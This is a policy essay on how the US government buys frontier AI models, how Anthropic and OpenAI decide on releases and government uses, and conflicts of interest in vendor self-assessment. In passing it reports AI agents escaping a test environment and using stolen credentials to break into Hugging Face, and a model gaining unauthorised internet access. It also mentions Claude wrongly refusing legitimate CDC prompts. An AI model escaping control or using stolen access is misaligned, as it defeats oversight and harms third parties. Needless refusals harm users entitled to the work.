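GSA tried to do something similar for civilian agencies through a standard contract clause. The first version, from March 2026, barred models from refusing requests on the basis of the vendor's own policies. It also included a licence for the government to use the model for any lawful purpose.

The licence and the bar on refusals would have different effects. Suppose a benefits agency asks a model to search claimants' social media posts for signs of fraud, which the vendor's usage policy forbids. The licence would stop the vendor from objecting, but the model might still refuse because of its training. Under the bar on refusals, that refusal would breach the contract. To comply, the vendor might have to train a separate government model that refuses less, as Anthropic did for classified work, and then check that the extra training had not weakened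 refusals it wanted to keep.

GSA revised the clause in June and again in September. The clause also covers the government's right to test a model and suspend its use, a more ordinary power for a buyer. Under that right, an agency that finds too many refusals can stop using the product, but the vendor does not have to change it. A civilian vendor's position therefore depends heavily on whether its contract bars refusals or only lets the government test the model and suspend its use.

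A clause like this could affect more vendors than the Pentagon's designation, with much less publicity. The designation targeted one company, which sued. A standard clause would apply to every company that wants to sell through the catalogue, and if a company that dislikes it decides not to sell, there may be nothing for a court to review. But GSA has to offer terms that the leading vendors will accept, or its catalogue will lack the products agencies want most.

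### Export controls in June

The government used a different power on June 12, when the Commerce Department reportedly placed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It lifted them on June 30, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. US export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export even when it happens inside the United States, which may be why Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone instead of only blocking customers abroad.

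A supply chain designation restricts what the government and its contractors buy, while an export control restricts whom a company may supply, including private customers with no ties to the government. The Commerce Department did not need a contract with Anthropic to impose export controls. The controls also did not depend on the company refusing "all lawful uses", since they concerned who could have the models and not what the Pentagon could do with them.

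Of all these measures, the export controls had the most immediate effect on Anthropic's business. The Pentagon could cut the company off from one group of customers, while the Commerce Department made its two best models unavailable to everyone for over two weeks. Anthropic kept its military limits throughout. Even so, the episode would worry any vendor in a dispute with the government, because a company that can choose to give up defence contracts still needs permission to sell its main product to survive.

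Meanwhile, officials were eager to use the technology themselves. In April the White House had discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports said that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying it. This interest is consistent with the export controls, since a government may want to use a powerful model while keeping it from foreigners. But it is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's claim that Anthropic was too dangerous to have as a supplier.

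### Dependable tools or candid suppliers?

The main argument for excluding a vendor over its limits is that a military needs tools that work when it uses them. If a missile-defence system refuses an order, people may die, whether the refusal came from malice or good intentions. Testing cannot cover every situation in a war, so it cannot rule out such a refusal. When a company says it will train its models according to its own view of acceptable use, the Pentagon has a good reason to prefer a supplier that lets the military decide which uses are acceptable.

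Stopping the Pentagon's direct purchases of Claude may not be enough, because contractors can build the model into their own products. An order that covers subcontractors solves this problem and is simpler than checking thousands of individual uses. Lin answered that ordinary procurement rules already include ways to deal with risky subcontractors, and that the Pentagon had not explained why these would fail.

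The main argument against exclusion is that it could discourage other suppliers from setting limits or being open about them. Anthropic told the Pentagon which uses it would not support, and said that its models were too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. A military should want to know this before it relies on a product. The former officials warn that no company can keep a promise to develop AI safely "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation". In *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (2026), Clay Calvert of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, criticises officials more broadly for making flimsy security allegations against businesses and attacking them on social media.

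Suppose two vendors sell models that sometimes refuse to select targets. One discloses this during negotiations and asks for an exception in the contract. The other signs the "all lawful uses" term without mentioning the refusals and hopes they won't come up. The first vendor is more likely to get the label, even though the second vendor's product is more dangerous to the soldiers who depend on it, because nobody has warned them that it may refuse.

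The Pentagon could reply that it punishes the refusal to sign, not the disclosure, since a vendor could admit the weakness and still sign. But the vendor would then be promising to allow a use for which it thinks its product is unfit, and signing would not make the model more reliable. A better rule would let the Pentagon reject a product for a particular system whenever it doubts the product will work, and keep the supply chain label for suppliers that hide something. This would protect commanders from unexpected refusals without giving vendors a reason to conceal them.

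So far, the government's leverage over a vendor has depended mostly on whether it could find a substitute. Excluding Anthropic leaves the Pentagon without Claude rather than with a version that has no limits, which is tolerable only because xAI, OpenAI, Google and others were willing to sell. The Pentagon was still using Claude during the phase-out, and officials elsewhere wanted Mythos, so they evidently did not see the alternatives as complete replacements.

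Anthropic had leverage because it had a product the government wanted and plenty of other customers. Harris and Cho report that public use of Claude surged after the dispute, although contractors became more cautious. A start-up that depended on defence contracts would probably have signed before the deadline. If it had refused, it might not have survived long enough to win in court.

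## Who inside the company decides on release and on government use?

In February 2026 Dario Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms on Anthropic's behalf, and Sam Altman's OpenAI reached its own deal within hours of the deadline. As chief executives, the two men also have the main say over when their companies release a new model, and both are responsible for revenue. Both companies have boards and committees, and Anthropic also has an independent trust, but these bodies mostly advise, receive reports or choose directors. Both companies publish the main steps that lead to a release, but neither seems to have published a procedure for deciding which government uses to accept.

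| Decision | Who proposes | Who advises | Who decides | Who else could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases a model | Staff experts, who write the risk assessment | Other staff and usually trusted outsiders | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust, if the case leans heavily on what rivals do |
| OpenAI releases a model | Safety and research staff | Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership | The board, whose safety committee oversees these decisions |
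| Anthropic accepts a government use | Not public | Responsible Scaling Officer, on large contracts | Chief executive, in the Pentagon dispute | Not public |
| OpenAI accepts a government use | Not public | Not public | Apparently the chief executive | Not public |

### Anthropic's path to a release

Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft a report, and colleagues look for gaps in it. The draft then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Under the policy, these two make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is good enough and on any plans for release. After deciding, they send the report and their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Both bodies must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies'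 models already pose.

The risk reports are not tied to releases, so a model can be on sale for months before the board sees a full report on it. Anthropic does publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, but its policy has no general requirement that the board approve releases.

In April 2026, the Trust gained the right to ask for an outside review of a risk report and to approve the choice of reviewers, and the company now has to brief it regularly, according to Anthropic's change log. The review can be public or private. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Trustees worried about a new model might therefore get an outside opinion five weeks after the executives had approved the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board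 and the Trust consider a report, and that it may require this later.

These powers help the trustees find out what is going on but do not give them a veto. Publishing a critical review could still embarrass the executives into changing course.

Anthropic requires that outside reviewing organisations, their individual reviewers and the reviewers' bosses have no financial interest in the company. Its own chief executive, Amodei, could not meet that standard, since he held about 245 million Anthropic shares at the end of September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. This greatly reduces what they personally gain from a higher share price, but a founder who wants to give away as much as possible still has a reason to want the price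 to rise.

### What the share listing changed

Anthropic went public in November 2026. It was already a public benefit corporation, a type of company under Delaware law whose directors must weigh a stated public mission alongside profits. As a further safeguard, the founders had added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of shares (see Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023)). These shares let the trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, elect and remove a majority of the board.

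For the listing, Anthropic created a second special share, which belongs to a company that the seven founders control. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including electing the directors the Trust does not choose, so public investors cannot outvote the founders on these matters.

The Trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to act through the directors it elects. The founders may also be able to overrule the trustees if employees support them, according to thezvi's reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees hold special shares that vote on certain matters, allocated almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity.

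The Trust's control of the board also makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, on its nominating committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report republished by The Standard. So the Trust, a safeguard against commercial pressure, has given a senior executive more say over who joins the board.

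The board now has a safety and risk committee with two members. One is Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, whom the Trust appointed to the board. The other is Chris Liddell, who worked in the White House during Trump's first term. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows how a company deals with a strict regulator, but neither man is known as an AI safety specialist. thezvi makes a similar complaint about the Trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

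The founders' majority protects Anthropic from investors who want faster releases, but it also reduces the influence of any investors who want more caution. Meta resisted shareholder activists who tried for years to raise children's safety at annual meetings. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, The Straits Times reports.

The new share structure leaves the release decision with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. The listing mainly affects who could replace them.

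### OpenAI's path to a release

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends which safeguards a model needs, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee provides "oversight", which could include the power to reverse a decision. The first version of the framework, from 2023, gave the board an explicit veto, according to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023). OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed any case in which the committee overruled the executives.

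The advisory group's chair is an OpenAI employee. In 2025 it was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, and the role rotates every year, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. OpenAI says rotation brings in fresh perspectives. It also means that a chair who regularly annoys the company's executives will soon return to an ordinary job under them.

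OpenAI added more steps after a group of its AI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by OpenAI's own staff, and release to outsiders. A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use.

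The company's description of the senior reviewers' role is ambiguous. It says its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board committee. That could mean that only difficult cases reach the group, or that the staff who run the reviews decide which cases do.

There is good evidence that these reviews can delay a model. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in August the company paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold. On September 20, a research model got limited internet access through a misconfigured network service, and OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese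 news report on the November document.

OpenAI also lets staff below the top executives stop work. If its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show it is a false alarm. If they can't, the company expects them to pause the activity. This power is much more concrete than any the advisory group has on paper, but it applies to activity already running, not to the decision to release a model.

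OpenAI's head of safety does not report directly to the chief executive. When Johannes Heidecke left the post in summer 2026, OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations, and Saachi Jain took over, reporting to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. An internal memo quoted by WIRED said that "release cycles have come down greatly", which made it harder to coordinate safety work. Glaese has to keep research moving while supervising the person who may want to slow it down. But a safety chief who works closely with researchers may hear about problems sooner.

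OpenAI has repeatedly reorganised its safety teams. TNW reports that it dissolved the Superalignment team, to which it had promised 20% of its computing power, in May 2024 and closed that team's successor in February 2026. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had also split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said that the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain (TNW, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The two accounts may describe the same arrangement. This turnover is a practical problem for government buyers because the people who vouched for one model may have left or changed jobs by the time the next one arrives.

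### Who says yes to a government?

Anthropic does not seem to have a public rule on who in the company grants government agencies exceptions to its usage policy, or on what evidence is needed. An agency that wants permission for something the policy normally forbids has to negotiate with the company. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) responds to new patterns of misuse, including government propaganda offices that used Claude to run networks of fake accounts, so it concerns governments that abuse the product rather than agencies seeking exceptions.

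Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer checks large contracts against the company's safety framework, but most government uses fall outside that framework. In the dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei and other executives negotiated, and Amodei announced the refusal. The main public accounts do not mention a vote by the board or the Trust. Anthropic also offered to let the military call in real time to request an exception, but it has not publicly said who would have had the authority to decide.

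OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement within hours of the Pentagon's move against Anthropic. Three days later, after public criticism, it announced an amended surveillance clause. OpenAI has not said whether the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee reviewed the wording before the announcement.

Critics saw within a few days that the original clause might not cover location data from brokers. The amendment suggests that no internal review had caught this gap, or that executives had gone ahead anyway. A lawyer assigned to look for such gaps could probably have found it before the announcement.

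OpenAI's release process would not necessarily have helped. A safety review can establish that a model is unlikely to escape from its network or help build a weapon, but whether the Pentagon may use that model to profile citizens is a question about the customer. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with California and EU law, covers catastrophic and systemic risks from externally deployed models and some internal ones. A model on a classified network presumably counts as externally deployed, but an ordinary surveillance project would not normally count as a catastrophic risk.

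Much less is public about Google, xAI and Meta, none of which has described how it decides on government uses in nearly as much detail as Anthropic and OpenAI give for releases. Google has not published its classified contract with the Pentagon, and press accounts of the terms do not identify who approved them. At xAI, a board would have difficulty restraining the chief executive, because the share listing of its parent company, SpaceX, concentrated power in Elon Musk's hands, according to The Straits Times.

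### Former officials and reserve officers

People with government careers sit on several of these bodies. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to run the NSA, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee in 2024. In August 2025 Anthropic set up an advisory council on national security whose members included the former senators Roy Blunt and Jon Tester. In Anthropic's announcement that the lawyer Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had become a trustee, the Trust's chair praised his background in "law, governance, and international affairs".

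In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in the Army Reserve, including Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Shyam Sankar of Palantir and Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer. The Pentagon announced OpenAI's prototype agreement the same month. No public evidence links the two events, but an officer who advises the Army on technology while his employer sells technology to the Pentagon has a conflict of interest, even if he takes no part in purchasing decisions.

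Former officials can also make a company a more careful supplier, because they know how agencies interpret their legal powers and which vague clauses will cause trouble. Anthropic had such advisers and still refused the Pentagon's demand, so these ties do not guarantee agreement with the government. But an advisory council has no vote and its advice is usually confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic's council recommended the refusal.

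### Staff as a check

Employees have affected several of these decisions. Google promised in 2018 not to build AI for weapons after a staff revolt, but it has since dropped that promise. OpenAI employees were among those who protested the company's Pentagon deal. In 2026 Jasmine Wang, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, and 1,385 others signed a petition asking the US government to pace AI development. Wang guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10% of all employees at the leading AI companies.

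Others have resigned. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, quit in early 2026, partly because of changes to the company's safety policy, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. Another Anthropic researcher resigned after the Hugging Face break-in and gave warnings that got lawmakers' attention. Resigning can attract publicity, but people who resign can no longer see from the inside what the company does next.

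Anthropic staff can report possible breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously through a formal channel, and an outside party checks once a year whether the company has followed the policy's main procedures, as Williams and Freund note. In February 2026 Anthropic expanded the reporting channels and added a way to make informal inquiries, under a policy that also deals with retaliation, which it published in March. An employee who thought an agency was breaking Anthropic's limit on surveillance would probably have to raise it some other way, because the channel is for breaches of the safety framework and that limit is in a different document.

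### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

OpenAI dismissed Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni around the start of October 2026. All three worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks. METR had investigated the Hugging Face break-in with OpenAI's permission. Balesni worked with other companies on keeping models' written reasoning readable, so that people can spot bad behaviour.

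Korbak says OpenAI told him in person that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking company secrets. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that he denies leaking any.

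OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers described in their public letter. They said OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and they declined to discuss the details of an employment matter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* has the full statement, and the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives both sides.

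Both sides seem to accept that contact with outside safety groups played a role. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that the misconduct went further than sharing information with an outside firm, which implies that such sharing was part of it. The two sides disagree about whether the researchers broke a clear rule and whether OpenAI would have enforced that rule against less critical employees. Only the investigation file could settle this, and OpenAI has not released it.

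The researchers had antagonised some company interests, but that does not show they were innocent. A company with valuable secrets must also be able to enforce confidentiality. OpenAI's refusal to give details may also protect the former employees' privacy, but it leaves the remaining staff unable to tell what the three did wrong. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* calls clear and good rules on this a key early test.

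The outside assessors whom OpenAI admitted in November must follow one such rule. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more people. But a worried employee is unlikely to approach an assessor who has to tell the employer, especially a few weeks after the dismissals.

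In an earlier dispute of this kind, OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT, the Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false" (KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*). Employees have to judge the risk of speaking up from the pattern of such cases, even though each may have an innocent explanation.

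### Do special corporate structures restrain commercial pressure?

OpenAI's original structure was supposed to let directors put safety ahead of profit, because they had no duty to make money for shareholders. In November 2023 the directors fired Altman. The company reinstated him five days later, after pressure from Microsoft, other investors and staff who owned equity, and two of the directors who had fired him resigned. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* reports that Anthropic's general counsel assured anxious customers and investors that the same thing could not happen there.

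Anthropic's Trust is better protected from investors than OpenAI's old board was. It still depends on the staff, because if the trustees replaced the board against the wishes of most employees, they could find that nobody wanted to work for the company. If thezvi has read the prospectus correctly, the founders and employees could resist the trustees without threatening to leave.

Anthropic has a mixed record of keeping its promises. In 2023 it promised to define its next level of safeguards, ASL-4, by the time a model reached ASL-3. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it had not fully done so when it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the promise, and that its policy did include capability thresholds for ASL-4. Shortly before the release, it also changed a footnote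 so that its security standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, and called this a minor revision.

The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* notes that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment on February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei the ultimatum. Two days later Amodei turned down the Pentagon, which Anthropic estimated could cost it several billion dollars. Its Trust and legal form were the same on both days. Anthropic dropped one promise because of competition and risked a large loss to keep another, so the executives' own judgement of which promises were worth keeping explains the two decisions better than the company's structure does.

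There are other signs that companies do not always put commercial timing first. Anthropic activated part of its safety framework just before its shares went on sale, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). OpenAI's pauses delayed it relative to its competitors. But those pauses followed security failures that had alarmed lawmakers and customers, and in November California sued the company over what the state's attorney general called a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development" over safety (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). OpenAI may have paused because its internal safeguards worked, or because continuing would have been worse for business.

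The structures could still have helped in ways that are hard to observe. An ordinary board that stood to lose billions might have pressed Amodei to sign, and directors chosen by a disinterested trust are less likely to do that. A better test would be a case in which the Trust or the board committee stopped executives who wanted to release a model or accept a contract, but neither company has disclosed one.

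## What conflicts of interest arise when a vendor assesses its own model?

A vendor that tests its own model has a financial reason to find it safe. US procurement law mostly does not treat this as a conflict of interest, because it deals with work contractors do for the government, not with what sellers say about their own products. There is good evidence from another industry that assessors report more honestly when the company they assess neither chooses nor pays them.

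### How a vendor's interests can bias its findings

A vendor loses sales every week that it delays releasing a finished model. OpenAI accepted that cost in 2026 when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra. But much of the benefit of a delay goes to people other than the vendor. Suppose another month of testing would cost a vendor $200 million in revenue and have a 1% chance of catching a flaw that would do $50 billion of damage. On average, the testing would prevent $500 million of damage. If the vendor expects to pay for only a tenth of any damage, the testing would save it an average of $50 million, which is less than the lost revenue, so it has a financial reason to skip the tests.

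A vendor that writes its own safety threshold can also change it. Just before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic removed protection against sophisticated insiders from its security standard. There may have been a good reason, but outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is correcting an unrealistic rule or relaxing one it is about to break. However, Anthropic also gave the same model stronger safeguards than its bioweapons trial strictly required, which is evidence against simple bias in its own favor.

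A vendor that chooses its own tests has even more freedom, because outsiders rarely hear about tests it didn't run or publish. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of looking safe on any one test through luck. If the vendor runs ten independent tests, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look reassuring, and the vendor could publish only that one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, or whether the vendor softened or withheld bad results. Even when outsiders take part, they may see only some of the work. For example, METR (2026) reviewed only the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report.

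Candidly reporting a model's flaws can also put a government contract at risk. Since Anthropic was excluded from Pentagon work, other vendors have had a reason not to record a finding that their models are too unreliable for weapons. Ordinary procurement rules could have a similar but milder effect. Under a September 2026 proposal, contracting officers would presume a company unfit for a contract if its past performance was "seriously" deficient, unless the causes were beyond its control or it had taken meaningful corrective action (described by the law firm Wiley in *FAR Council Issues Second Round Of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*, 2026). The rule makes sense for late deliveries, but it also gives a vendor a reason not to report that its model failed on the job.

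The vendor's staff may have money at stake too. Many Anthropic employees, for example, own shares in the company. If a risk assessor holds $3 million in shares and a report of a serious flaw would lower the price by 5%, the report would cost her $150,000. Anthropic does not accept outside reviewers who have a financial interest in the company, but it can't apply that rule to its own assessors while it pays them partly in shares.

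Money may not be the strongest influence on employees who assess their own company's model. Someone who joined the company because they thought it was more careful than its rivals will find it easy to believe that its latest model is safe, and this can bias their assessment even if they are completely honest.

### Bias and incapacity

A vendor can also misjudge its model because it doesn't know how to test for a problem. For example, Anthropic gained nothing when Claude refused legitimate prompts from the CDC. Anthropic's bioweapons tests are ambiguous mainly because nobody has a much better method.

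A biased assessor should err mostly towards approving the model, while one with poor tests should miss some dangers and also raise some false alarms. With many assessments, one could in principle distinguish bias from incapacity by checking whether the mistakes mostly favour approval. But there are few assessments to compare, and it often takes years to find out who was right.

Bias and deception need different remedies. An assessor with no stake in the result removes much of the bias, but may know less about the model than the people who built it. Brundage and colleagues grade audits by four levels of assurance, and an auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible, even for independent experts with good access.

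Bias can also leave a vendor unable to measure a risk. The vendor decides how much to spend on developing new tests, and a test that might reveal an expensive problem is an unattractive investment. After a few years of declining to fund such tests, the company can truthfully say it doesn't know how to measure the risk.

### What procurement law counts as a conflict

US procurement law recognises three classes of organizational conflict of interest. The Government Accountability Office, which rules on disputes over federal contracts, first set them out in a 1995 decision, and the regulation itself only implies them, according to the law firm Steptoe. The definitions below follow a proposed rule in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025).

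| Class | What the conflict is | How it could arise with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal access to information | A company has government information that its competitors lack and that could help it win a contract | A vendor's cleared staff see an agency's plans for its next AI purchase while helping to run the current model |
| Biased ground rules | A company's work for the government influences the requirements or selection criteria for another contract, which it could then win | An agency pays a vendor to design the safety test for a purchase, and the vendor picks one that its own model passes |
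| Impaired objectivity | A company has a financial or other reason to give advice that is not impartial | An agency pays a vendor to compare several models, including its own |

The rule on these conflicts is still in subpart 9.5 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, in the part about contractors' qualifications. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, Congress ordered an update in 2022 after a public outcry over a consultancy that had advised drug companies and their regulator at the same time. In January 2025 the Pentagon, GSA and NASA proposed moving the rule to a new subpart 3.12, on business ethics, and adding explicit definitions and standard clauses that would require bidders to disclose conflicts.

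The Trump administration then began rewriting the whole regulation. Schwabe (2025), another law firm, noted that the new version of Part 3, released in September 2025, left out the proposal. A Department of Commerce (2025) memo told the department's contracting officers that "subsequent policy" would deal with it. In March, the rule was still in its old place in the codified text of the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Subpart 9.5* (2026), and the proposed rewrite of Part 9 in September did not substantively change it. Officials are therefore applying a rule that predates frontier AI, and the update is more than two years late.

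Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, contracting officers must look for conflicts of interest early and avoid, neutralise or mitigate the significant ones before they award a contract. In one of the regulation's examples, a company that provides engineering and technical direction for a submarine's powerplant may not supply any part of the powerplant, though it may supply the navigation system. By the same reasoning, a firm that designs the tests for a military targeting system and evaluates the results should not supply the system's AI model. But this restriction does not apply to a contractor with overall responsibility for developing the system. An integrator such as Palantir could therefore design the tests for a model it had chosen, unless another rule or the contract prevented it.

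The provision closest to self-assessment bars agencies from paying a contractor to evaluate its own offers, or a competitor's, "without proper safeguards to ensure objectivity". It would apply if an agency hired Google to rank Gemini against Claude, but it does not cover the tests Google runs on Gemini before release for its own purposes and then describes to customers. The rules on specifications also exempt a company that supplies data about its own product at the government's request.

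An agency head can also waive the rules in writing. Companies that help an agency write specifications as industry representatives, under government supervision, can still sell to it afterwards. The regulation doesn't cover Other Transaction agreements, such as the Pentagon's prototype awards. The 2025 proposal would also have exempted purchases of commercial products, which might include some off-the-shelf AI.

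Procurement law has good reasons to let sellers test what they sell, but self-assessment becomes a problem when an agency has no other assessment and treats the seller's as impartial advice. A vendor's risk report can then influence a purchase as much as a consultant's evaluation would, without being subject to the conflict rules that would apply to the consultant.

### Faculty, Accenture and Anthropic

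Hiring an outside firm can reproduce the same conflict. In September 2026 Anthropic said Faculty, a British AI firm owned by the consultancy Accenture, would be its first embedded evaluator, with staff working inside Anthropic. Reuters reported that the planned work includes evaluating models, testing them adversarially and checking whether they behave as intended. In October the two companies were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings.

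Accenture has a large business interest in Claude. Anthropic (2025) announced in December that the two companies were forming the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, "built around Claude". About 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on the model, and Anthropic became one of Accenture's select strategic partners. Less than a month later, Accenture agreed to buy Faculty, which had roughly 400 staff. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, was to become Accenture's chief technology officer, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). Reuters still described Warner as Faculty's chief executive in October. If he holds both jobs, the head of the evaluator is also a senior executive of a company that makes money helping customers adopt the model.

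Both firms also work for governments. eWeek's *Accenture Expands AI Capabilities With Faculty Acquisition* (2026) reports that Faculty built an early warning system for Britain's National Health Service during the pandemic. Accenture told investors in March 2025 that US federal work brought in about 8% of its worldwide revenue in its 2024 financial year, which is roughly $5 billion.

Impaired objectivity is the clearest problem. If Faculty reported that Claude was unsafe for some common use, Accenture could lose consulting work, and it would have trained thousands of people on a product that was harder to sell. The 2025 proposal's definition of this conflict includes the interests of a company's affiliates, so having Faculty and the Claude practice in separate parts of Accenture would not avoid it. But the definition concerns advice to the government, and Faculty's client here is Anthropic.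 Procurement law would become relevant if an agency hired Faculty or Accenture to judge whether Claude was safe enough to buy.

Unequal access to information is a smaller worry. Faculty's evaluators could learn about Claude's weaknesses before anyone else, and Accenture could use that knowledge in a bid to build Claude into an agency's systems. That would be unfair to other integrators, but the information would come from Anthropic, whereas the proposed definition covers information from the government. Anthropic can prohibit the evaluators from sharing the information by contract, and Accenture can set up a firewall to keep it from its sales staff.

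A conflict over ground rules would arise if a government paid Faculty to help write its AI testing requirements, because Accenture could then bid to supply systems that had to meet them. Even without intending any harm, Faculty could favour methods it already used on Claude. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but Faculty's work with the British government makes it a realistic possibility.

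Under the American regulation, a contractor that helps an agency process licence applications from an industry should not consult for any of the applicants at the same time, or for a reasonable period afterwards. Faculty would be in much the same position if it advised a government on whether to approve frontier models while working for Anthropic.

Faculty has worked on safety with both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it does not depend on a single AI company. Accenture could also suffer if it vouched for a model that then failed at one of its clients. "Evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report," Warner told Reuters. For these reasons Faculty may do good work, but its judgement on Claude lacks the independence a government buyer would want. Faculty would be more useful providing technical findings that somebody else could check than deciding whether Claude is safe.

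### Scale AI as tester and supplier

Scale AI, an American company that became known for supplying training data to AI developers, has had even more roles. In February 2024 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office chose it to develop methods for testing language models. That November, Scale launched Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama model for military and intelligence customers. In February 2025 it announced that the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, had picked Scale as its first outside evaluator. Four months later, Meta bought a non-voting stake of about 49% in Scale for around $14 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, who now leads Meta's AI work.

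Scale is a second case, and it fits the category of biased ground rules better than Faculty does. It helped develop the Pentagon's testing methods and sold a product that those methods might be used to judge. Even an honest engineer at Scale would naturally test for the strengths and weaknesses of the models the company knew best. Meta's investment also gives Scale a reason to judge Llama leniently or its competitors harshly.

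Meta's shares in Scale carry no votes, so Meta does not formally control the company. But an owner of almost half a company's shares can influence it in other ways, especially if the owner is also a customer. Rival developers also worry that a company that tests their models or supplies data for them may learn things valuable to Meta.

It is not known whether any of this has biased a government decision. The announcements do not show that an agency used Scale's tests to choose between Defense Llama and a competing product. An agency that did so would need to keep Scale out of the comparison or have someone else repeat the tests.

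### Does it matter who pays the assessor?

The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where many polluting plants had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants, randomly assigning about half to a different system.

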